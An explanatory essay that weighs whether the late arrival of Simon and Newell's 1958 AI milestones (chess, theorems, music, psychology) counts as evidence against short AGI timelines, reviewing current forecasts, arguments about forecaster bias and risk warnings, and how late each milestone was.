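# Whether the late arrival of the milestones Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 is evidence against short AGI timelines

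## What did Simon and Newell predict, and what counts as a short AGI timeline?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs within the same period. None of the four happened in that time, and the episode became a common example of overconfidence about AI. People now cite it against a newer forecast, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years. AGI here means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people.

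### The talk of 14 November 1957

Simon and Newell were making predictions about their own field. Simon came to computers from the study of organisations, where he had worked on how limits of information and computation keep human decisions from being fully rational. He then wrote the first heuristic programs with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a solution, useful where no systematic procedure will finish in reasonable time. Newell had met the idea as a physics student in the classes of the mathematician George Polya, as Laird and Rosenbloom recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992). One of the early programs, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems in logic. Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize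 in economics in 1978.

Simon presented the predictions in a speech at a banquet in Pittsburgh, during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research is the use of mathematics to run organisations, for instance to schedule a factory's production. Simon and Newell were jointly responsible for the speech's content. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of the speech, appeared in the first 1958 issue of the journal *Operations Research*.

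In 2020, the economist Timothy Taylor used his blog, the Conversable Economist, to reprint long extracts from Simon's talk, which show what the predictions were based on. Simon said that his audience's methods worked for "well-structured" problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known computation. Most executive decisions are not like that. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody can write down the exact quantity that a good school system maximises. Simon said that computers had begun to handle such problems too, by using heuristics, and that programmers could even make them learn to do it.

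Simon's evidence was a short list of programs. One learned to tell images of two characters apart, and another discovered proofs. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a judge Simon trusted found the music interesting. A machine designed small electric motors to order, one program played checkers fairly well, and a few played rudimentary chess. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". He then extrapolated from them, and from the speed of the research, to four predictions for the next ten years.

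The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The third was that a computer would write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

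Only the chess prediction describes an event that anyone can date without argument. The others depend on words such as "important", "considerable" and "most", so two people could agree on every fact about a piece of computer music and still disagree about whether it met the standard.

Ten years from the banquet is 14 November 1967. Some writers count from publication instead and get 1968. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that lists forecasts about AI with their outcomes, does so in its entry on the chess prediction. The choice hardly matters, since computers had met none of the four conditions by either date. (The chess title took until 1997.)

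The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions in a letter to the journal within months. In *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summed up the charges as incorrectness, irresponsibility and sensationalism, and answered each in turn. Simon still defended the predictions forty years later. In e-mails to the computer scientist William Rapaport, who had asked for the source of the chess prediction, he called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He did not explain why he considered them successful. The ten-year forecast of the chess title was plainly wrong about the date, so he was presumably judging the predictions by something other than their dates.

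### The step from four milestones to AGI

None of the four predictions is about AGI. A computer can be world chess champion and be unable to do anything else. Shortly after the list, Simon did make a prediction about general ability. He said that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that their abilities would grow until they could handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. He said this would happen "in a visible future", which suggests that it was near but sets no deadline.

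The talk therefore contains four dated forecasts of specific achievements, which failed, and one undated forecast of general machine intelligence, which the passage of time could not refute. Using the episode as evidence about AGI requires an inference from the first kind of forecast to the second, and later users supply that inference themselves. AGIRecord does so without explanation when it lists a prediction about chess among predictions about AGI. Taylor is more careful. He observed in 2020 that computers were still far from Simon's "visible future", and concluded that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate what remains to be done. He also wrote that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove present optimism unfounded.

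Taylor's lesson depends on the premise that people who misjudge the date of a computer's chess victory are liable to misjudge the date of AGI in the same direction, and that so are their successors sixty-odd years later. That may well be true, but it is a claim about forecasters, and the 1958 text alone cannot establish it.

### Timelines, reference classes and base rates

In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is a prediction of when AGI, or some stated ability close to it, will arrive. In this report, a timeline is *short* if it predicts arrival within about five years of the forecast date. The five-year limit is a convention. For a forecast made in late 2026, it falls near the end of 2031.

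The argument from 1958 also uses two terms from statistics, *reference class* and *base rate*. Suppose a builder promises you a new kitchen in three weeks, but seven of the builder's last ten customers tell you that their jobs ran over. Those ten jobs are your reference class, the set of past cases with which you compare the new one. The base rate of overruns is the share of jobs in that class that ran over, which is 70%. A sensible customer starts by assuming a 70% chance of an overrun, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about this kitchen.

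Choosing a reference class is harder than calculating its rate. If you use a builder's past jobs to estimate the chance that your kitchen will be late, he may object that four of the late jobs date from before the firm hired a second fitter. A neighbour may tell you that almost every kitchen in town runs over, whoever builds it. Each is proposing a different class with its own rate. The problem is worse for the 1958 predictions, because they are four forecasts made by the same two people on one evening. They could belong with all forecasts about AI, with forecasts by the founders of any technology, or with forecasts of single achievements as opposed to general ability.

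### What forecasters expect in 2026

Present timelines differ by decades, and so do the events that they are about.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, has one of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This is narrower than AGI, since such a system might be poor at law or medicine. They give a chance between 35% and 65% that something closer to AGI will arrive before 2028, which they describe as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

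These dates had recently changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues ran several simple extrapolations from the recent trend, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

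Heads of AI companies have made similar forecasts. At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his remark with the views of a wider group of experts. People who chose to fill in a forecasting survey for 2025 gave a timeline that was still short but less extreme. Their median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These volunteers are probably keener on AI than most people.

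The best-known long forecast comes from a much larger and less self-selected group. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts the machines. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and 2047 is the year in which the average reached 50%. Writers often call it the median respondent's date, which is not quite right. A year earlier, the same procedure had put the 50% date at 2060.

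Researchers' answers to this kind of question, including the 2047 figure for all tasks, seem to depend partly on how it is asked. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the result was 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is made of tasks. The format of the question mattered too. Respondents who had to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who had to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

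The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. In this survey, AGI means an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

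The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and, under the same assumption, a median year of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 20% (80% of 25%), and it does not pass one half until the later 2050s. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so comparing them does not show that experts have grown more doubtful since 2023. The panel answered six months before the AI Futures Project revised its dates.

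Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It shows how far the dates shift when a forecaster requires deployment in the economy as well as capability. But definitions cannot explain all of the spread. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, including physical ones, which is in most respects a harder test than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and still obtained the slightly earlier year. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

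The AI Futures Project's figures imply a probability of AGI by the end of 2031 that is probably above one half, if nobody slows development down. The expert panel's figures imply a probability well below one fifth. Forecasters in 2026 already know what present systems can do, how fast they have improved, and that enthusiasts tend to be early. The 1958 predictions, whose deadline passed in 1967, are a reason to move from an estimate between the two towards the panel's only if they add something to that knowledge. The question is whether, given everything else forecasters know, the missed deadlines should lower the probability of AGI within about five years.

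## How are the missed deadlines used in arguments about AI timelines and risk?

People who cite Simon's failed forecasts draw at least four conclusions from them: that AGI is not near, that forecasters should move their dates later, that nobody knows the date, and that the people who warn of danger from AI have lost their credibility. These conclusions do not fit together well. Google DeepMind quotes a sentence of Simon's to support planning for AGI before 2030 as well as for later dates, while the website Mind Matters quotes the same sentence to open an attack on AI hype.

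### The sentence that most of them quote

Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", a few years after the four predictions, and it is not one of them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who traces AI's overconfidence back to the field's beginnings in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), dates the sentence to 1960. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI forecasts that also lists the chess prediction, takes it from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The archive doesn't name its author, but The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits Patrick Grady. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the prediction failed in either case.

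Simon's twenty-year forecast is better evidence than the chess forecast that a founder of the field once expected AGI far too soon, because it has a date and is about general ability, so no inference from chess to AGI is needed. However, machines still cannot do all the work that people do. That milestone has already taken at least three times as long as Simon allowed, and the full error can't be measured until it arrives, whereas the error in the chess forecast can be measured now.

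Some writers cite the 1957 talk for its passage about a "visible future", which sets no deadline. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes that passage as an early definition of general intelligence rather than as a failed forecast. Boys Who Cried AI is unusual in using the chess prediction itself, which it categorizes as AGI. That category evidently covers more than AGI, since it also includes a 2015 remark by Chris Urmson, then the head of Google's self-driving car project, that he meant to make sure his eldest son would never need a driving licence.

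### Always wrong before

The bluntest of the arguments goes like this:

1. Every past forecast that machine intelligence was near has been wrong.
2. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
3. Therefore today's forecasts are wrong too.

In *We Have Been Here Before*, Silva lists advocates of new technologies who "will not think twice to make audacious predictions", starting with Simon's twenty-year prediction. Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* (2024) also opens with Simon, as the first case in a "long and inglorious history of overpromising and underdelivering".

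The first premise is true, but it would be true whether AGI were two years away or two hundred. Nobody has built AGI, so every forecast that put it before today has failed, and this will still be so on the day before AGI arrives, if it ever does. On the morning of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, every forecast that had put powered flight earlier was wrong too. The chess prediction was 29 years overdue in 1996, a year before IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. A long wait is still some evidence against AGI arriving soon, because it is more likely if the problem is very hard. But this only supports a lower probability of AGI soon, which is much less than the argument concludes.

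Careful sceptics seldom rely on the missed deadlines alone. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) conclude that AGI will not come "for many years". They cite a failed forecast, but only to dispute predictions of mass unemployment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later the profession's biggest problem in the United States was a shortage of staff. Their case against early AGI is mostly technical. They argue, for instance, that companies tune their models to the benchmarks, and that mistakes accumulate over long tasks. An AI agent that makes an error at 1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. New systems can confirm or refute such claims within months, and nothing Simon wrote in 1960 is evidence for or against them.

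### Biased towards early dates

A milder argument is that forecasts of machine intelligence are usually too early, rather than always wrong. If past forecasters set their dates too early on average, and whatever misled them still misleads forecasters now, then we should move present forecasts later. AGI within five years would still be possible, but less likely than enthusiasts think.

Luke Muehlhauser gathered material on the first premise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016). To support the impression of "widespread over-optimism in the early days of the field", he quoted some of the earliest published predictions, including Simon's "visible future" prediction. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests a cause that would support the second premise. He writes that people jump between the different time scales on which technologies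 develop and spread, and end up with "outrageously wrong" predictions. By his account, just getting from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years. If Brooks is right, the correction should be large for a forecast that depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and smaller for one that expects present methods to reach AGI with more computing power.

In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues describe a more specific fault, a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias". Experts tend to put AGI about two decades away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey of AI researchers still fits this pattern, with a 50% date of 2047. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether recent progress has ended it.

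But always predicting AGI in twenty years is different from always predicting it too early. If AGI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 was fifty years too early, while one made in 2023 was thirteen years too late. Moving the second forecast later would make it worse. The pattern also doesn't describe the AI Futures Project, whose dates are a few years away, not two decades. Those dates may well be too early, but a habit of saying "twenty years" cannot be the reason.

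One advantage of treating the missed deadlines as evidence of a bias toward early dates is that the bias could in principle be measured. This would require knowing how early past forecasts were, whether forecasters still make the same error, and how much they already correct for it. If a forecaster has already added five years because of Simon's missed deadlines, a reader who adds another five is correcting the same error twice.

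### Uncertain in both directions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from AGI, and one of its core assumptions is that it is uncertain when AGI will arrive. It argues that eminent experts have badly misjudged when technologies would arrive, and that AI forecasters in particular have an "underwhelming track record", so planners should spread probability over a wide range of dates.

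The paper gives two examples of wrong forecasts by Nobel laureates. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear reactions as a source of power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Rutherford thought a technology was out of reach when it was close, and Simon made the opposite mistake. The paper also lists current forecasts that disagree by decades, and some that changed quickly. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of 2052 for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

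The paper therefore concludes that "caution is merited when placing significant mass on any particular future trajectory". It counts AGI before 2030 among the plausible outcomes, defining AGI as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In practice, this means a company needs safety measures that it can apply at any time. DeepMind cites Simon's failed prediction as a reason not to rule out short timelines, which is nearly the opposite of how Silva and Mind Matters use it.

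This reasoning can raise or lower a forecaster's probability of AGI within five years, depending on where they start. Suppose one forecaster gives it 90% and another gives it 1%. Each admits a 30% chance that their own reasoning is worthless, in which case they would fall back on a rough 15%. The first then drops to about 68% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 15%), and the second rises to about 5%. Simon's failure is therefore a reason for both confident enthusiasts and confident sceptics to be less certain.

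DeepMind's two examples cannot show that predictions are too late as often as they are too early, since anyone looking for an example of each could find one. If nearly all wrong predictions about AI have been too early, forecasters would need to shift their dates later as well as spread them out.

### Warnings from people who were wrong about dates

The last of the four arguments is about danger. Its premises go well beyond anything in the record of 1958:

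1. People who said that powerful AI was near have repeatedly been wrong.
2. People who are wrong about dates are unreliable about the rest of the subject, including its dangers.
3. The people who now warn of danger from AI belong to this group.
4. Therefore we should discount their warnings.

A popular version of the argument appeared in September 2026 on the conservative website Townhall, where *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) turned Hinton's admission that he had misjudged AI's effect on jobs into a lesson about AI "doomerism". Hinton is a natural target because he is now among the best-known people warning of catastrophe. He had predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and said that people should therefore stop training them. The advice was bad because, as Hamel and Zanini point out, finding anomalies on a scan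 is only part of a radiologist's job. But a shortage of radiologists does not show that they read scans better than software does, and it is even less relevant to whether people could lose control of AI.

Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on society and industry, made a more careful case in April 2026. His Palladium article *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through aerial bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource exhaustion or a planet too hot to live on. He finds much the same pattern in each. Scholars describe an extreme that is possible in principle. Some of them then argue, on looser grounds, that it will come soon, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. The public waits "about twenty or thirty years" and then loses interest. He places fear of AI in this series and mentions earlier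 waves of enthusiasm when specialists believed general intelligence was close.

Landau-Taylor wants people to judge each prediction on its "technical merits" and does not treat the pattern as a refutation. He advises holding out for a full argument with no critical step missing. Demanding this higher standard of proof is reasonable, and it is weaker than the discount in the argument above.

Landau-Taylor's record also makes the people who gave the warnings look worse than it should. A warning that people act on can later look like a false alarm. Landau-Taylor himself describes how industry learned to filter its waste and replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And if a prediction that everyone will die came true, nobody would be left to record it as a success.

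Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion, a new theorem, some music and a better psychology, all of which they welcomed. Their missed deadlines are therefore evidence about how well AI pioneers judge dates, not dangers. Using them to discount Hinton's fears requires assuming that Hinton shares Simon's faults, and that being bad at judging dates makes a person worse at judging danger. Hinton's own mistakes are better evidence of how reliable his judgement is.

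### What one false alarm is worth

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked this style of argument in an essay about what he calls the "coffeepocalypse". A thread on Twitter had described how people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe, and suggested that AI would be safe too. Alexander's parody is about a person who wrongly believed that halibut were not fish. That person was mistaken, and therefore AI is also a kind of fish. (He adds that the coffee story is not even a good example. The fear was that coffee houses would breed revolutions, and he thinks that they did.)

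In much of the essay, Alexander looks for a better argument behind the bad one. He suggests that the coffee story may be meant to remind readers of many needless panics. He replies that people have also taken some dangers too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. For the reminder to support the argument, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He puts this somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

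Alexander argues that whether the story is even a small piece of evidence depends on how the arguer found it. Suppose we do not know whether 30% or 60% of past worries were needless. Someone who looks for a needless worry will find one in either case, so finding it does not help us tell which figure is right. If they had instead drawn a worry at random, a needless one would be twice as probable under the higher figure, so drawing one should make us slightly more confident in that figure. Even then, Alexander doubts that a single draw would matter much, given how much else we know about what is dangerous and what is safe.

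People remember the 1958 predictions because they were bold and they failed, so they are not a random sample of forecasts. Boys Who Cried AI, the archive that lists the chess prediction, has a similar filter. Under its *Methodology & scope*, a forecast whose date has passed qualifies only if events have refuted it or the forecaster has retracted it, which excludes forecasts that came true.

Alexander then admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, had used the story of Rutherford and Szilard, and Alexander had thought it a helpful caution against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. On reflection, he could not see how it was better than the coffee argument, since both cite a past case in which people were wrong. The criticism also applies to DeepMind's paper, which uses the same story, although its argument requires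 only the modest conclusion that experts can be badly wrong.

### When a discount is fair

None of this justifies raising one false alarm after another, because attention is limited and each alarm takes up some of it. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) discusses an article by two business professors, Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, and complains that failed prophecies "take time, money, and energy" from more promising work.

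A series of false alarms is also evidence in a way that a single anecdote is not. Suppose that 5% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that a group of experts warns about 90% of the dangerous ones. If the group also warns about 10% of the harmless ones, a technology it warns about has a 32% chance of being dangerous. If it warns about 60% of the harmless ones, the chance is only 7%, barely above the original 5%, and an official with limited time would be right to give its warnings low priority.

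This is the best case for a discount, and I think it is sound as far as it goes.

The argument from a forecaster's bad record applies to warnings that we take on trust. If the forecaster also gives reasons that we can check, the bad record doesn't weaken those reasons. Anyone who uses the argument also has to count the same forecasters' successes, and to count alarms about danger separately from promises of progress.

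Someone who keeps such a count may come to trust the warnings more. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a 2015 conference where people worried about AI dominated the discussion. He wrote an article for Vox that treated their concern as a distraction from helping poor people and animals. Eleven years later he finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and he now gives their predictions much more weight. His evidence has weaknesses, since he works for a funder he once profiled under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and the people he remembers from the conference are those who went on to do well. They correctly predicted that AI would become very important, but whether it will be catastrophic is still open. Their success, like Simon's failure, is therefore only indirect evidence about whether their fears are justified.

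### Wrong about when, or wrong about whether

A person can be wrong about when something will happen but right that it will, and many who doubt short timelines make this distinction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs first, and is scornful of small, secretive companies that promise AGI within a few years. Yet in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is very sceptical of early dates, but still describes AGI as a potential existential threat that is "worth worrying about today".

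The distinction between AI's risk and its timing goes back at least to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll that included a question about the risk of an "ultimate" takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Missed deadlines could not settle this question because it did not specify a date.

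The two kinds of error can be linked, however, because a date and a warning sometimes depend on the same premise. Someone might expect disaster in 2028 because they think present methods will by then produce a system far more capable than people. If 2028 passes and those methods have clearly stalled, both the date and the warning lose support. But the warning that any system much more capable than people would be hard to control does not depend on how soon such a system arrives.

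A later date also changes what it makes sense to do. Suppose that if AGI arrives with nobody prepared, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000 units. Five years of preparation would cut the chance to 3%, which saves 20 units on average. The work costs 10 units if it starts now, and 6 if it starts in five years, when people know more about the systems they are preparing for. AGI arrives either in five years or in thirty. The average gain, compared with doing nothing, is then:

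| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait five years, then start | 0 | 14 |

If the early date has a 40% chance, starting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8.4 (60% of 14). If it has a 20% chance, waiting is worth 11.2 and is the better choice. The two are equal at about 29%. Evidence that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early could therefore justify a delay, but in this example it could not justify doing nothing. The reason to prepare would disappear only with evidence that the disaster is much less probable than 5% or that preparation does not help, and the late arrival of a chess computer is not evidence for either claim.

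The example ignores interest, and including it would favour the sceptic. At 3% a year, a saving of 20 units in thirty years is worth about 8 today. Waiting five years and then preparing would cost about 5 in today's terms, so it would still be worthwhile, but only slightly. It would not be worthwhile if the disaster were smaller or the remedy more expensive.

The expected date of AGI also affects which preparations are worth funding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* focuses on measures that developers can build into current systems, and leaves out foundational research that might take many years but could eventually make AI safer. DeepMind made that choice because AGI might come soon. The less likely AGI is to arrive early, the stronger the case for also funding the slower research.

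## How late was each of the four milestones?

Computers took about 39.5 years instead of ten to beat the world chess champion in a match. A milestone's *lateness ratio* is the time it took divided by the time its forecasters allowed. For chess, the ratio is about 4. The other three predictions have no single ratio, because their wording is so vague that a generous reader could date the milestone decades earlier than a demanding one would.

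The table measures time from the talk of 14 November 1957 and lists the most lenient reading of each prediction first. For conditions still unmet, it gives the ratio as of December 2026, and this ratio grows by 0.1 each year.

| Prediction | What counts as meeting it | Date | Years taken | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Winning one game against the champion | February 1996 | 38.2 | 3.8 |
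| | Winning a match against the champion | May 1997 | 39.5 | about 4 |
| | Holding the official title | Unmet | over 69 | over 6.9, or void |
| Theorem | Deriving an equation that a person sees is the answer to an open question | 1966 | 8 to 9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| | Checking the cases in a human proof (four-colour theorem) | June 1976 | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| | Finding a proof that people had missed (Robbins problem) | October 1996 | 38.9 | 3.9 |
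| | Settling a famous open problem (unit distance) | May 2026 | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| Music | Interesting one competent judge | Before the talk | 0 | 0 |
| | Passing for Bach or Mozart among experts | By about 1997 | up to 40 | up to 4 |
| | Winning critics' esteem for original work | No agreed date | over 69 if unmet | over 6.9 if unmet |
| Psychology | Most theories treat the mind as an information processor | 1980s, roughly | 22 to 32 | about 2 to 3 |
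| | Most theories are programs | Probably unmet | over 69 | over 6.9 |

These ratios somewhat understate how far off the forecasts were. Simon and Newell said "within ten years", so ten years was their upper limit, not their best guess. If they expected a computer chess champion after seven years, that expectation was off by a factor of 5.6. Nobody knows what they privately expected, so ten years is the figure to use, but it is not comparable with the median date that a modern forecaster gives.

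### Chess

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes this as the first time a computer had defeated a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time controls. Deep Blue had already won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, but it lost that match 4–2. Dating the milestone from that game barely changes the ratio.

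Simon and Newell had predicted a world *champion*, however, and Kasparov's title was not at stake. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) notes that the match took place under the auspices of the ACM, a society of computer scientists. A few informed observers thought that Kasparov had lost his claim to the title anyway, according to *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on a chess history website. Crocker (1997) argued in a mailing list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship, because IBM had built it to beat one player.

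Simon foresaw a real problem when he added the proviso about rules that bar computers. In 1987 a program called Hitech finished first in the Pennsylvania state championship, and people argued over whether a computer could hold the title. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1988 Hitech won again and became state champion. If the rules of the world championship exclude computers, the 1958 prediction is void on a strict reading, however well computers play. Winning the official title therefore depends as much on chess officials' decisions as on what computers can do, so the 1997 match is a more sensible date for the milestone.

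Another strict standard is that a computer must beat champions regularly. Beeson points out in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that this had not happened by October 2002, when another champion drew with another program. By that standard, the ratio is above 4.5.

When the deadline came in 1967, computers played far below the level needed to win the world chess title. MacHack VI, written by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship that January and scored half a point from five games. *MacHack Attack* gives its provisional rating afterwards as 1239. Its rating soon reached about 1400, which the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* equates with a good high-school player.

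MacHack was some 1,400 points short of world-champion level, judging by the figures in Berliner (1988), *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*. Berliner put MacHack at about 1440 and his own program, Hitech, at 2405 some 22 years later, a gain of roughly 45 points a year. He calculated that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if the trend continued, and ten more years at that rate lead to about 2850. On the rating scale, a player 400 points stronger should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

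Berliner's forecast also covered ten years, and Deep Blue won a year before the deadline. Berliner could extrapolate from two decades of computer chess ratings, but Simon and Newell had none to work from, since MacHack was the first program good enough to be rated on the national scale.

Deep Blue's victory counts as the chess milestone whether or not it won in the way Simon had imagined, because Simon and Newell predicted a result without specifying a method. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, think it won differently, because Simon wanted to teach computers the rules of thumb that experts use, while Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second. Simon disputed this contrast, at least in print. He and Munakata argued that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed between the two matches, enough to look a fraction of a move further ahead, so most of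 the improvement must have come from better chess knowledge.

### An important new theorem

The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In the extracts from his talk posted on the Conversable Economist, Simon describes the Logic Theorist as a program that discovers proofs, and says he doesn't mean verifying them, which a simple procedure could do. Checking a proof somebody else designed would therefore not fulfil the prediction. He didn't say whether the computer must also think of the theorem. If it must, none of the usual candidates qualifies, because people posed all of the questions.

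The earliest candidate dates from 1966, before the deadline. A user was steering an interactive program called SAM towards a known theorem and noticed that an equation SAM had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question. Beeson mentions the case in a footnote. Counting it would mean the prediction came true on time, but the user, not the program, recognised the discovery, and few people would call the result important.

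The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, was an important result. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains the strategy, which goes back to a failed proof of 1879. Mathematicians assume that some maps need five colours and consider the smallest such map. They draw up a list of local patterns, at least one of which must appear in every map, and show that each pattern is *reducible*, meaning that if four colours are enough for the map without the pattern, they are also enough with it. The smallest map that needs five colours must contain a pattern from the list, and removing that pattern leaves a map that needs only four. Four colours are therefore enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

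Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the list to nearly 1,500 patterns and had a computer test each one. The work took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, which calls the result the first major theorem with a computer in its proof. Mathematicians argued about whether to trust the proof, and the journal's editors required an independent program to check the calculation. Beeson concludes that it did not fulfil the prediction, because people had reduced the problem to a set of cases and the computer only checked them. Beeson is right by Simon's own distinction between finding and verifying, so the ratio of 1.9 understates how late this milestone was.

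With the Robbins problem, the computer did find the proof. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that all its laws follow from three short equations. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms in a sum do not matter, and the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

If + means "or" and n means "not", the left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which equals x. So the equation is true in Boolean algebra. The hard part was proving the converse, that anything obeying the three equations must obey all the other Boolean laws. Robbins could not do it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students also studied the problem.

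EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, solved the Robbins problem on 10 October 1996, after a search of about eight days. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, explains that S. Winker had shown by hand in the early 1980s that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). By 1996 a program had proved Winker's step as well. EQP assumed that no such pair existed and derived a contradiction, in a finished proof fifteen lines long.

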